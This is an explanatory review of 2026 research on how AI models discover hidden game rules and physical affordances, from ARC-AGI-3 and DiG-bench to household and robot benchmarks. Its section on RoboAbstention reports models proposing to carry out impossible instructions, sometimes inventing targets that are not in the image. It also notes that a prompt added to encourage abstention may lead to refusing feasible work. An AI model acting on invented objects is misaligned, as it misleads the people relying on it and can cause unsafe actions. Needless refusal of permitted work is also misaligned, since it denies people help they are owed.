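Because of the square, inefficiency lowers the score sharply. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. If it works at the same pace but gets stuck after the third level, it scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. ARC Prize stops a run when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level, since finishing the level at that point would earn only 4 per cent of its credit. A very low score can therefore mean either that the agent was slow or that it never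 understood the game.

To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level, so those who gave up do not affect it. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it, and its statement that humans can solve every game is based on this rule. But OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that the average tester scored only 48 per cent on the public games.

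The score counts every action, whether the agent is experimenting or carrying out a plan. An agent that correctly guesses a rule from its prior expectations therefore scores higher than one that finds it through careful tests. A high score shows that the agent knew early what to do, but other evidence is needed to show how it knew.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

At the launch in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. The table shows later official scores on the semi-private games, in per cent. The dates come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

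| Date | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 but doesn't name the setup. The scores it lists for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match their adapter scores, so the Fable score is probably an adapter score too.

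The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it grows long. Neither feature gives the model information about a game's rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. Across reasoning settings, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard setup. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

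OpenAI saw a similar effect with an older model, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent by retaining its reasoning and condensing old context. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fairest way to compare providers. That is a good reason to keep it, but the standard score then depends on both how well a model discovers rules and how well it writes notes about them.

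Direct evidence suggests that models discover rules in the standard setup and later lose them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) traced when GPT-6 Astra recognised each mechanism in the public games. Astra later abandoned or distorted its understanding of 55 of the 221 main mechanisms it had recognised in the standard setup, compared with 4 of 132 with the adapter. The comparison is rough because much of the adapter's reasoning is hidden from outsiders, so the researchers could find fewer signs of recognition or forgetting. Still, the difference is large, and Astra finished 12 of the 25 games in the standard setup and all 25 with the adapter. In TALES, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a handicap similar to the standard setup's, because the researchers discarded its reasoning after every step.

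Progress has also been uneven across models. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent in November on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. It scored 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently be good at inferring a rule from evidence somebody else selected and poor at games in which it must gather the evidence itself. The games also require more memory and planning, so the gap does not reflect exploration ability alone.

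### DiG-bench: the same games with the rules supplied

Battleday and colleagues designed DiG-bench to remove some of these complications, and ran it between May and August 2026. Its 70 games consist entirely of short strings of text, and most offer fewer than ten actions, each a single character. The agent always has a list of legal actions but must discover what they do and how to win. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench has no penalty for extra steps within a level's limit, so an agent can try experiments that do not lead directly towards the goal.

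Many of the games also have a creative mode, a sandbox in which steps do not count towards that limit. In one public game, the player learns on the second level that activating an object written as "n" builds a bridge. The third level has a barrier too wide for the bridge. One player went into creative mode and found that standing on a tilde tripled the bridge's length. Back in the main game, the player let the remaining steps run out to restart the level, carried the tilde to the barrier and crossed. The player had to set up a new situation to discover the tilde's effect, because practice with the original bridge would not have revealed it.

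Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, more than any other model that played them all. Qwen 3.6 27B, the weakest, won one. For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt, though some took more than an hour. This shows that the games are fair but does not give a human success rate, because Battleday and colleagues recruited people who enjoy puzzles and counted a game as beatable after a single win.

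Their most informative experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which won 18 games without the rules and 69 when the prompt included a short description of the dynamics and the winning condition. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels with the rules and two without. It also almost stopped using creative mode once it had the rules, as one would expect if it had been using that mode to look for them.

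The comparison isolates discovery unusually well because it changed only the description, which, unlike the booklets in TextQuests, gave no advice on strategy. If Gemini had failed because it could not plan or read the observations, knowing the rules should have helped much less.

The description included the goal, so the gap of 51 games reflects the difficulty of finding out both what actions do and what to aim for. Battleday and colleagues also noticed that Gemini seemed to play worse as its history grew. A model that knows the rules can skip much of the exploration, so part of its gain may come from shorter histories. The researchers ran this experiment only on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already a generation old. Opus 5 won 50 games without being given any rules, so it could have won at most 20 more if it had known them.

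Agent software that had helped on ARC-AGI-3 did not help on the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench. Opus 5 running in a product called Prime Agent had scored 95.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on these tiers it did no better than Opus 5 in the basic harness. One likely reason is that the basic harness already preserved each model's reasoning between turns where the provider allowed it, which is much of what the ARC adapter adds. Solving the remaining games required something other than memory.

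### Translating ARC-AGI-3 into text

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of the public games as short strings, keeping the logic as close to the original as they could. Gemini cleared every level of all five. It took a mean of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, but the medians were almost equal, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people.

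This suggests that perception is a confound in the original games. A model typically receives an ARC-AGI-3 frame as a grid of 4,096 colour codes. To learn what a key press does to an object, it must first recognise that some of those codes form an object and that the same object has moved since the last frame. A person sees both at a glance. A model given a short string instead can skip most of this processing.

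*ARC-AGI-3* concludes instead that the way the frames are presented cannot be what holds models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a variant of one public game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers at Duke University had built. But the Duke harness let the model run its own Python code on the history of frames. Code can find the connected cells of one colour and compare their positions before and after an action, so the harness may have solved the perceptual problem rather than shown that there was none. In another game the score stayed at 0 with the same harness, which suggests that some games have a different obstacle.

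The translation experiment does not settle the question either. Some puzzle logic in ARC-AGI-3 is spatial and has no exact equivalent in a string, so the translated games may be easier. They also came from the public set, whereas Gemini scored 0.4 per cent on the harder semi-private games. The harness changed too, and carried Gemini's reasoning over from turn to turn in the translated games. The results for GPT-6 Astra show that this can make a large difference. The jump from 0.4 per cent to winning every translated game is probably due partly to perception and partly to these other differences.

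### A maze with an unexplained switch

The most negative result comes from MultiNet v2.0, a gridworld released as an early preview in November. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures of a maze from above. The agent has six commands: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle and done. They told the agent that it must reach the goal tile, but not what the objects in the maze are for.

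Some mazes contain keys and doors. Each key has the same colour as its door, so an agent can infer the connection from the picture. Other mazes contain switches and gates. A switch looks like a circle on the floor, and an agent that stands on it and toggles opens a gate elsewhere in the maze, but nothing in the picture links the two. The researchers reasoned that because keys and switches take about the same number of actions to use, a model that can use keys but not switches must be failing to discover what a switch does.

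Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each tried 50 mazes once. They solved 6 of the 150 episodes and none of the 105 with a switch and gate, although in 38 of those the agent stood on a working switch and needed only to toggle. Of the 132 toggles the models issued, 15 opened a door, 2 flipped a switch and 115 did nothing. The paper attributes these toggle counts to the switch episodes in one place and to all 150 episodes in another. They must cover all 150, because some of the doors opened in mazes without a switch. The number of toggles tried in the switch mazes is therefore unknown.

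Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models failed at affordance discovery and that their perception, navigation and execution were good enough. The first claim is plausible, but the results for mazes without a switch and gate cast doubt on the second. The models solved only six of the 45 episodes in those mazes, and none in the rest. In 41 of its 46 failures, Claude spent more than half of its last 30 actions driving into walls. Walls are familiar objects, so an agent that keeps driving into one has probably misjudged where it is or failed to notice that it hasn't moved.

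Length is another complication, because the models never solved a maze that needed more than 45 actions, with or without a switch. Only 69 of the 150 episodes were short enough, and at least 24 of those must have contained a switch and gate, since only 45 episodes in the whole set did not. Solving none of the short switch mazes is still a poor result, but it is weaker evidence than failing all 105 switch mazes would be if length were not a factor. Within the short mazes, the number of gates explained about 26 per cent of the variation in the agents' progress and path length explained about 1 per cent, which supports the view that gates were a real obstacle.

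The switch is less familiar than the door, and it also works differently. An agent opens a door by toggling from a neighbouring cell, but it has to stand on a switch to use it. An agent that applied what it had learned from doors would toggle next to the switch, see no change and might reasonably decide that the circle was decoration. The published counts do not separate such attempts from random ones. Guruprasad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one unfamiliar mechanism and that its appearance, rather than its unfamiliarity, could explain the result. They did not test people on the mazes, so it is unclear how quickly a person would think of standing on the circle and toggling.

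### Why explaining the rules helped in one study and not in the other

Before the main evaluation, Guruprasad and colleagues tried 12 versions of their setup on 15 other mazes, with 45 episodes for each version. In the baseline, the model received a text description of the current state along with the picture, and an example of a completed maze. It solved 27 of the 45 episodes. When it also received an explanation of how every mechanism works, it solved 25. This appears to contradict both DiG-bench and the study's own conclusion, since a model that fails because it doesn't know a rule should do better when told the rule.

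| Environment | What the agent observes | Solved without the rules | Solved with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiG-bench | text | 18 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| MultiNet trial mazes | text and pictures | 27 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| MultiNet trial mazes | pictures only | 5 of 45 | not tested |

The two studies are compatible if the models in the trial mazes already knew most of what was in the explanation. The rule that a key opens the door of the same colour is widely known, and the example of a completed maze may have shown other mechanisms in use. The models' failures in those mazes would then have had other causes, such as getting lost. In DiG-bench the rules were invented and often strange, so a description gave Gemini information it could not have guessed.

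Removing the text description had the largest effect in the trials, reducing the number of solves from 27 to 5. Guruprasad and colleagues chose this hardest version for the main evaluation because they wanted agents to infer the result of each action by comparing pictures. But to learn what a switch does, an agent has to notice that a gate on the other side of the maze has opened. If it cannot reliably compare two pictures, it will not learn this even after flipping the switch, and its failure to see the change will look the same as a failure to discover the rule.

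In the missing test, at the bottom right of the table, models that see only pictures would read how switches work before trying the switch mazes. If they began to solve the mazes, the study's conclusion would be much stronger. If they still failed, the problem would lie in seeing or navigating. The researchers plan to rebuild the mazes in text, which would separate the same causes by removing the visual difficulty instead. For now, DiG-bench provides the better evidence that hidden rules are difficult in themselves, while the mazes show that a visual interface can make a model fail completely before the rules matter.

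In the mazes, Claude's median reasoning was 234 tokens long after a move that changed nothing, compared with 579 after a move that made progress. An agent investigating why its expectation was wrong would reason longer after a failed move than after a successful one. The shorter reasoning could mean that Claude did not detect the failure, or that it detected the failure and ignored it.

### How people and models explore the same games

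Scores and step counts do not show what a player believed during a game. To find out, Liu, Warrier and colleagues paid people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In October 2026 they compared 144 games completed by 64 people with the public records of models playing the same games. Most of their comparisons use 119 successful runs by Claude and GPT models in three harnesses called VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World.

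The researchers listed 354 mechanisms, such as "clicking a green support removes it", and added code to the games to record when each first took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the transcripts and marked when each player first understood each mechanism. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 97.

People recognised 4.0 per cent of mechanisms before they first took effect, compared with 7.3 to 11.3 per cent for the models in the three harnesses. One person identified a green spot as the goal well before reaching it. Recognition this early has to come from the look of the scene, earlier levels or general expectations. Models correctly anticipated mechanisms somewhat more often than people did, but in both groups evidence of understanding usually appeared only after the mechanism had taken effect.

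Both groups also compared the games to familiar ones. One person thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, and dropped the idea when it failed. One model recognised a game as a form of peg solitaire, and another interpreted a different game by comparing it to Lights Out, an electronic puzzle in which pressing one light changes its neighbours. The designers had tried to avoid similarities with existing games, but having seen the right puzzle before evidently still helps in some of the public ones.

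People were more likely than models to try something just to see what would happen, with no particular hypothesis in mind. Such attempts made up 40.6 per cent of the actions people took at least partly to gather information, compared with 10.7 per cent for models. In both groups, about 49 per cent of these information-gathering actions tested a specific idea. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the annotators put another 35.5 per cent of the models' actions, but almost none of the people's, into a category that combined several kinds of exploration. The harnesses also affect the result. Schema has the model write the game's rules as a program and test it against what happens, and OPINE-World is also designed for testing hypotheses, so a model in either harness will nearly always have a hypothesis.

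Exploring without a hypothesis matters most when the player would not think of the right idea. In the MultiNet mazes, an agent that tried the toggle command on every odd-looking tile, for no particular reason, would have found the switch. The models tried many pointless commands, but very few of them on a working switch.

In the records, people accepted 15 false beliefs about mechanisms and later corrected 11 of them (73 per cent). Models accepted 593 and corrected 451, which is nearly the same rate (76 per cent). However, models accepted about five false beliefs per run, compared with one for every ten human runs. Most of this difference may come from how much each group puts into words, since models state their beliefs in notes and code, while a person's unspoken false assumptions go unrecorded. People said 79 times that they did not understand a rule and had no explanation to offer, compared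 with 29 times for the models.

The comparison includes only successful runs. Players who clung to a false belief were less likely to finish, so the correction rates are probably higher than they would be across all attempts. The researchers also did not match the groups for effort, since they asked people to explain themselves in detail and not to hurry. On average, people took 90.8 actions between a mechanism's first effect and their first recognition of it, while the models in harnesses took 24.4. This is evidence that strong models can learn from few observations, but some of the gap must come from people who had no reason to limit their actions, or who understood a rule long before they mentioned it.

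### Assuming and learning in current models

A model that only applied its prior expectations could not have produced the best results of 2026. In DiG-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games, which is roughly how many a capable model wins when it cannot find out the rules. Opus 5 won 50 of the same games with no more information. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on games the public has never seen. Its notes recorded where objects were, the rules for how they interacted, and plans based on those rules.

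But broader training can also raise such scores, because a model that has trained on thousands of small games may recognise a mechanism that an earlier model had to discover. The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 named the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, whose rules combined in a more unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning, and that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test how a model handles novelty at all.

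An agent that states a rule before its first move is assuming that rule, even if the rule turns out to be correct. The assumption saves actions when the game is conventional, but in an unconventional game the agent starts out confident in a false rule. Whether it recovers depends on how it treats the first observation that doesn't fit.

Few of these results directly test rules that contradict an agent's expectations. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out familiar symbols instead of giving them misleading meanings, so its players start with weak expectations about what an object does. The switch in the MultiNet mazes contradicts an expectation only if the agent has already generalised from doors. DiG-bench comes closer with a game based on knights and knaves logic puzzles. Knaves always lie in the usual puzzles, but in this game they tell the truth whenever the knights outnumber them. Battleday and colleagues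 do not report separate results for games that overturn a convention. Tests such as EvoBelief's, which include misleading keys, are better suited to the question. Liu, Warrier and colleagues recommend more environments with mechanisms that defy common sense.

Even the strongest ARC-AGI-3 results come from environments where rules are unusually easy to test. ARC Prize says its games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, so one clean observation can settle what an action does in a given state. A player who gets stuck can also restart the level. An agent that has learned to trust a single observation would misjudge the sticky door that opens on four tries out of five.

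## What have household and robot benchmarks shown?

Household robots face limits that the games in ARC-AGI-3 leave out. A robot cannot undo dropping a plate, whereas a player can restart a level after a bad move. Objects also have weights and locations, so a robot may cross the house to reach a box and then find it too heavy to lift. What the robot can do depends on the tools it is holding, since it can wipe up a stain only while holding a cloth. It also depends on the robot's body, as in Gibson's example of a ledge that is a seat for an adult but not for a child.

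An embodied agent acts through a body in a physical or simulated space. Some embodied benchmarks describe the space in text and carry out commands such as "pick up the cup" automatically, so they test only whether the agent chooses a suitable action. Others give the agent camera images and require it to move joints or a gripper, so it can choose the right action and still fail to perform it.

### Missing steps in household plans

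Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, tested 18 language models on household tasks in two simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. The models are now history, but the way the researchers sorted errors is still useful:

- a hallucination error, in which the plan names an object or action that does not exist
- an affordance error, in which the plan applies an action to an object that does not allow it
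- a missing step, which often leaves a precondition of a later action unmet
- an additional step, often one that repeats something the agent has already achieved
- a wrong order of steps.

The reported rate of plan feasibility errors was 45.2 per cent, with missing steps at 19.5 per cent and additional steps at 14.2 per cent. Typically, a model's plan left out standing up when its character was sitting down, or opening a closed container before taking something from it.

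Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute some of these errors to reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what readers take for granted. People write "put the turkey on the table" without mentioning the plate. A prior learned from text can therefore be accurate about what people do in kitchens and still omit steps that a robot needs. The models in this test wrote a plan from the starting state, so their errors reflect their priors but reveal little about whether a model would recover after a refrigerator failed to open.

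Two benchmarks from early 2025 tested vision-capable models in simulated environments. *EmbodiedEval* (2025) describes agents that invented objects, overlooked objects in plain view, circled aimlessly and repeatedly picked things up. They also struggled to adapt after failed attempts, much like the agents in Zork I. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) tested 19 models on 1,128 tasks in four environments, ranging from household chores to individual robot movements. Its separate task sets for common sense, spatial awareness, visual perception and long-term planning help researchers locate the cause of a failure. But the agent's options include tool-related actions from the start, so it never has to discover that it needs a tool.

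### GroundAct and constraints that the instruction leaves out

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundAct*, built a benchmark in which the agent has to work out such needs for itself. They revised it in 2026 to include newer models. The benchmark contains 1,500 scenes described in text, mostly laboratories, offices and other workplaces, with an average of 43 objects in four or five rooms. The agent explores to locate objects and learn their properties.

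In one example, an agent has to clear a workbench with a mug, a 50 kg cable spool and a coffee stain on it. The instruction doesn't say what each item requires. The agent can lift the mug, but the spool exceeds its load limit, so it must recruit a partner, and it needs a cloth for the stain.

The simulator divides actions into basic ones, such as moving and grasping, and ones that require a tool, such as cleaning, heating and repairing. About 40 per cent of its 214 action types require a tool. The set of actions open to agent i is in effect

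Aᵢ = B ∪ T(hᵢ)

where B is the set of basic actions, hᵢ is whatever the agent is holding, and T(hᵢ) is the set of actions that those tools enable. When the agent grasps the cloth, the simulator adds "clean" to Aᵢ. When the agent releases the cloth, the simulator removes it. The object must still meet the action's other preconditions, including weight. If an object weighs more than the agent's maximum load, the agent cannot move it alone and has to ask another agent to help.

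The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the 15 models completed in each category.

| Category | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | put the red cup on the kitchen table | 95.3 | 93.5 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 89.7 |
| Explicit collaboration | two named agents cooperate to move a table | 92.5 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 56.0 |
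| Tool use | clean the dirty table | 89.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 56.4 |
| Attribute reasoning | move the heaviest box | 55.7 | 61.7 | 77.8 | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| Implicit collaboration | move the piano | 91.0 | 92.5 | 77.5 | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| Compound reasoning | clean the heaviest table | 79.4 | 72.9 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Compound collaboration | cooperatively repair a television | 53.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 | 48.5 | 28.6 |

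According to the abstract, success falls to "29-53%" when an action's feasibility depends on something the instruction doesn't mention. That range matches only the hardest category, compound collaboration. The best 2026 models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on tool use and implicit collaboration, where the instructions also leave out the constraint. The television example even states that the agents should cooperate. Low scores on compound collaboration may therefore reflect the difficulty of carrying out a long joint plan as much as a failure to notice an unstated constraint.

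The high scores on implicit collaboration also don't necessarily show that agents recognise when they need help. Human reviewers rejected a scene with a 30 kg cabinet because one agent could have moved it alone, so the tasks in this category are meant to require help. An agent that always recruited a partner would do well without comparing an object's weight with a load limit. To test this, researchers would have to include heavy-looking objects that one agent can lift.

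The models ranked unexpectedly on attribute reasoning, with GPT-4o, an old model, scoring highest and DeepSeek-R1 scoring lowest of the larger models. Across 12 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between attribute reasoning scores and scores on tool use or either of the simpler kinds of collaboration, although 12 models is a small sample. They conclude that comparing properties is a separate ability. But 13 of the 15 models did better on compound reasoning than on attribute reasoning, even though compound tasks such as cleaning the heaviest table also require a comparison. If comparing weights were the main obstacle, adding a tool should have made the task harder. Something else about the attribute tasks, such as their wording or the number of candidates the agent must inspect, probably lowered the scores.

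### What happened when agents saw everything

Wang and colleagues also gave some models a complete description of the environment at the start, including every object's location and properties. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate rose from 56.4 to 84.0 per cent on tool use but fell from 65.4 to 42.5 per cent on implicit collaboration. DeepSeek-V3's success rate on implicit collaboration also fell, by 9 percentage points.

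Tool use improved because the full description removes the need to search for tools. In the ordinary version, an agent that knows it needs a cloth still has to find one, so Qwen2.5-72B's failures there were largely failures to find the tool. The researchers attribute the other result to the amount of irrelevant information. The description includes the piano's weight, but it also includes the colours, materials and temperatures of dozens of other objects, and the model has to pick out the one number that matters.

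Exploration may instead have helped because of when it supplied information. An agent that tries and fails to lift the piano has a recent error message in its prompt, while an agent that plans from a full description may commit to a solo plan before it gets any feedback. Under either explanation, more information made the agent worse at recognising its limits or acting on them. The models in this experiment date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

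The second experiment tested whether a small model could learn from demonstrations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 20,346 pairs of instructions and actions from successful runs by Qwen2.5-72B, which had full access to the environment. The small model's success rate rose from 0.6 to 76.3 per cent on direct commands and from 1.8 to 45.0 per cent on tool use, but only from 1.5 to 5.5 per cent on implicit collaboration.

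Wang and colleagues infer that imitation taught the model common sequences of actions but not when a task requires a partner. The results are consistent with this, but the trained model also completed only 22.5 per cent of explicit collaboration tasks, in which the instruction tells the agents to work together. Its failures on implicit collaboration therefore combine trouble recognising that a task needs a partner with trouble cooperating, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

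### Instructions that a robot cannot carry out

GroundAct's validation process removed tasks with no solution. In real homes, people ask for objects that aren't there or tasks the robot cannot do, and the robot should then decline or ask a question. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues tested this in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (May 2026) with a benchmark called RoboAbstention. They took 1,250 images from robotics datasets and generated 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some ask for an absent object, such as a rubber duck. Others ask for something physically impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, or require an ability the robot lacks, such as smelling an orange.

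Each model saw one image and one instruction and replied with what it would do. Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, classified each reply as acting or abstaining, and its labels matched human labels on 97.5 per cent of a sample. The table gives abstention rates in per cent. The last column gives the false-attempt rate, the share of all 6,069 instructions for which the model proposed to act.

| Model | Absent object | Physically impossible | Missing ability | All instructions | False attempts |
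|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2 | 26.0 | 44.8 | 39.0 | 61.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 4.0 | 17.9 | 26.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 18.8 | 81.2 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7 | 6.0 | 19.6 | 16.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 90.8 |

Gemini Robotics ER, which Google built for planning robot actions, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models detected absent objects more often than impossible actions, but the percentages for impossible actions are rough because the benchmark has only 50 such instructions. Yeke and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's false attempts and found 430 replies in which it invented a target, such as a red card beside a box. In another 188, it proposed a physical test that the robot had no sensor for, such as squeezing an object to check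 whether it was soft.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2 per cent of instructions without reasoning and 9.8 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers suggest that more reasoning leads a model to devise workarounds.

The default prompt helps explain the low rates. It told the model to be action-oriented and to respond as a robot attempting the task, and it did not mention declining. When the researchers added a paragraph listing the reasons to abstain, Gemini Robotics ER's abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 tasks rose from 18.2 to 90.8 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4 to 88.3 per cent. This suggests that the models could usually recognise the problem but went ahead by default. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The added paragraph might also make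 a robot refuse work it can do.

Some of the false attempts were reasonable first steps. The researchers counted it as a failure when GPT-5.4 proposed to scan a desk for a missing note and pick it up once found. This accounts for 287 replies. A note that is outside a single photograph may still be in the room, and a robot would search to find out. The test measures what a model assumes from one view. Finding out whether the model would give up after an unsuccessful search requires a test in which it can move.

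### Knowing that an action is possible and being able to perform it

A real robot carries out "pick up the plate" as a series of arm movements. These can come from the language model itself or from a policy, which is a program that converts observations into actions. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a policy trained to map camera images and an instruction directly to arm movements.

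*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) compared these arrangements. Its simulated kitchen tasks stated the goal plainly, such as putting a plate on the stove, so the models did not have to discover what the objects were for. When the models chose every gripper movement themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the tasks, though newer models often reached and touched the right object before failing. All of the models did much better when a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed movements that they could accept, change or replace.

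Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent when the researchers gave it a cursor that it could place on the camera image to identify the object at that point and how far away it was. The arm and the available movements stayed the same, so many of the earlier failures must have come from misjudging where things were rather than from poor movement.

Speed is a third obstacle. Controlling a legged robot in real time would require about 83 decisions a second, but models without reasoning made one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while a model decided. Even then, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. A model can know that a healthy robot is able to stand without being able to make it stand.

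The experiments with MolmoAct also suggest that a model can recognise a failing movement without being able to correct it. On familiar tasks, every language model did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because the language models overrode good suggestions. The researchers then added three tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed its suggestions much less often on these tasks, which suggests that they noticed it was failing. However, they often could not correct the movement. Claude Mythos Preview completed a significant portion of these tasks.

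### Robot results since September 2026

Earlier benchmark scores quickly became outdated. In a September test on RoboDojo, a simulated manipulation benchmark, GPT-6 Astra ranked first among public entries, while other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2 per cent of trials, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). The researchers had to halt trials on a real robot because of unsafe actions. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) cautions against assuming that Astra's results apply to all leading language models and concludes that robots still need fast, precise pretrained control.

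By November, general-purpose language models held the top two places in an index of robot policies, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On the five benchmarks the company has tracked since January 2025, the best policy reliably completed 43 per cent of tasks, up from 25 per cent three months earlier. Playground counts a task as reliably completed if the policy succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. It also reports that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

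Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), also from November, shows more clearly which skills are missing. Language models running in coding harnesses controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, layouts and task details, keeping only the notes and code it had written.

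GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine in any episode. The instructions said where the dishes and laundry should go, so these failures must lie in seeing, grasping or placing the objects rather than in not knowing what a dishwasher is for.

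*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compared leading models in October on RoboColiseum, a simulation platform. In one task, described in the Chinese news article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* from 华尔街见闻, a robot had to lift a cooking pot with both arms. The model recognised the pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed. When the researchers added a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily, so the arms and controller were already good enough. The model had surely read many times that pots have handles, so it probably knew this but did not apply it to the pot in front of it.

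The four models in that test scored higher than a specialised robot policy on following instructions and spatial understanding, but lower on general manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. One response is to combine a language model with learned policies. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared such hybrid systems with Astra issuing commands directly. The hybrids did better overall in several manipulation studies. When they succeeded, Astra could set up the conditions the policy needed for its next action without planning the whole movement itself.

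Affordances depend on the agent. A robot gains affordances from a good grasping policy, just as an agent in GroundAct gains an action when it picks up a cloth. An agent that knows what robots in general can do may therefore be wrong about the robot it controls.

### Robots in surroundings that break their assumptions

Berman and colleagues included a navigation task that tests a false affordance. A simulated four-legged robot can see its goal across open floor, but invisible walls block the way. The agent's prior expectations and camera view both suggest that it can walk straight ahead, so it can discover the walls only when a movement fails. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 per cent on this task and Opus 4.7 scored 3 per cent, even though the newer model was better at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn.

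Models made similar mistakes in real surroundings. While guiding a physical robot towards a table, Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until the researchers stopped it. In another run, Opus 4.6 noticed a small bin, judged that it was safely left of the camera's centre and walked the robot into it. The robot's leg caught on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

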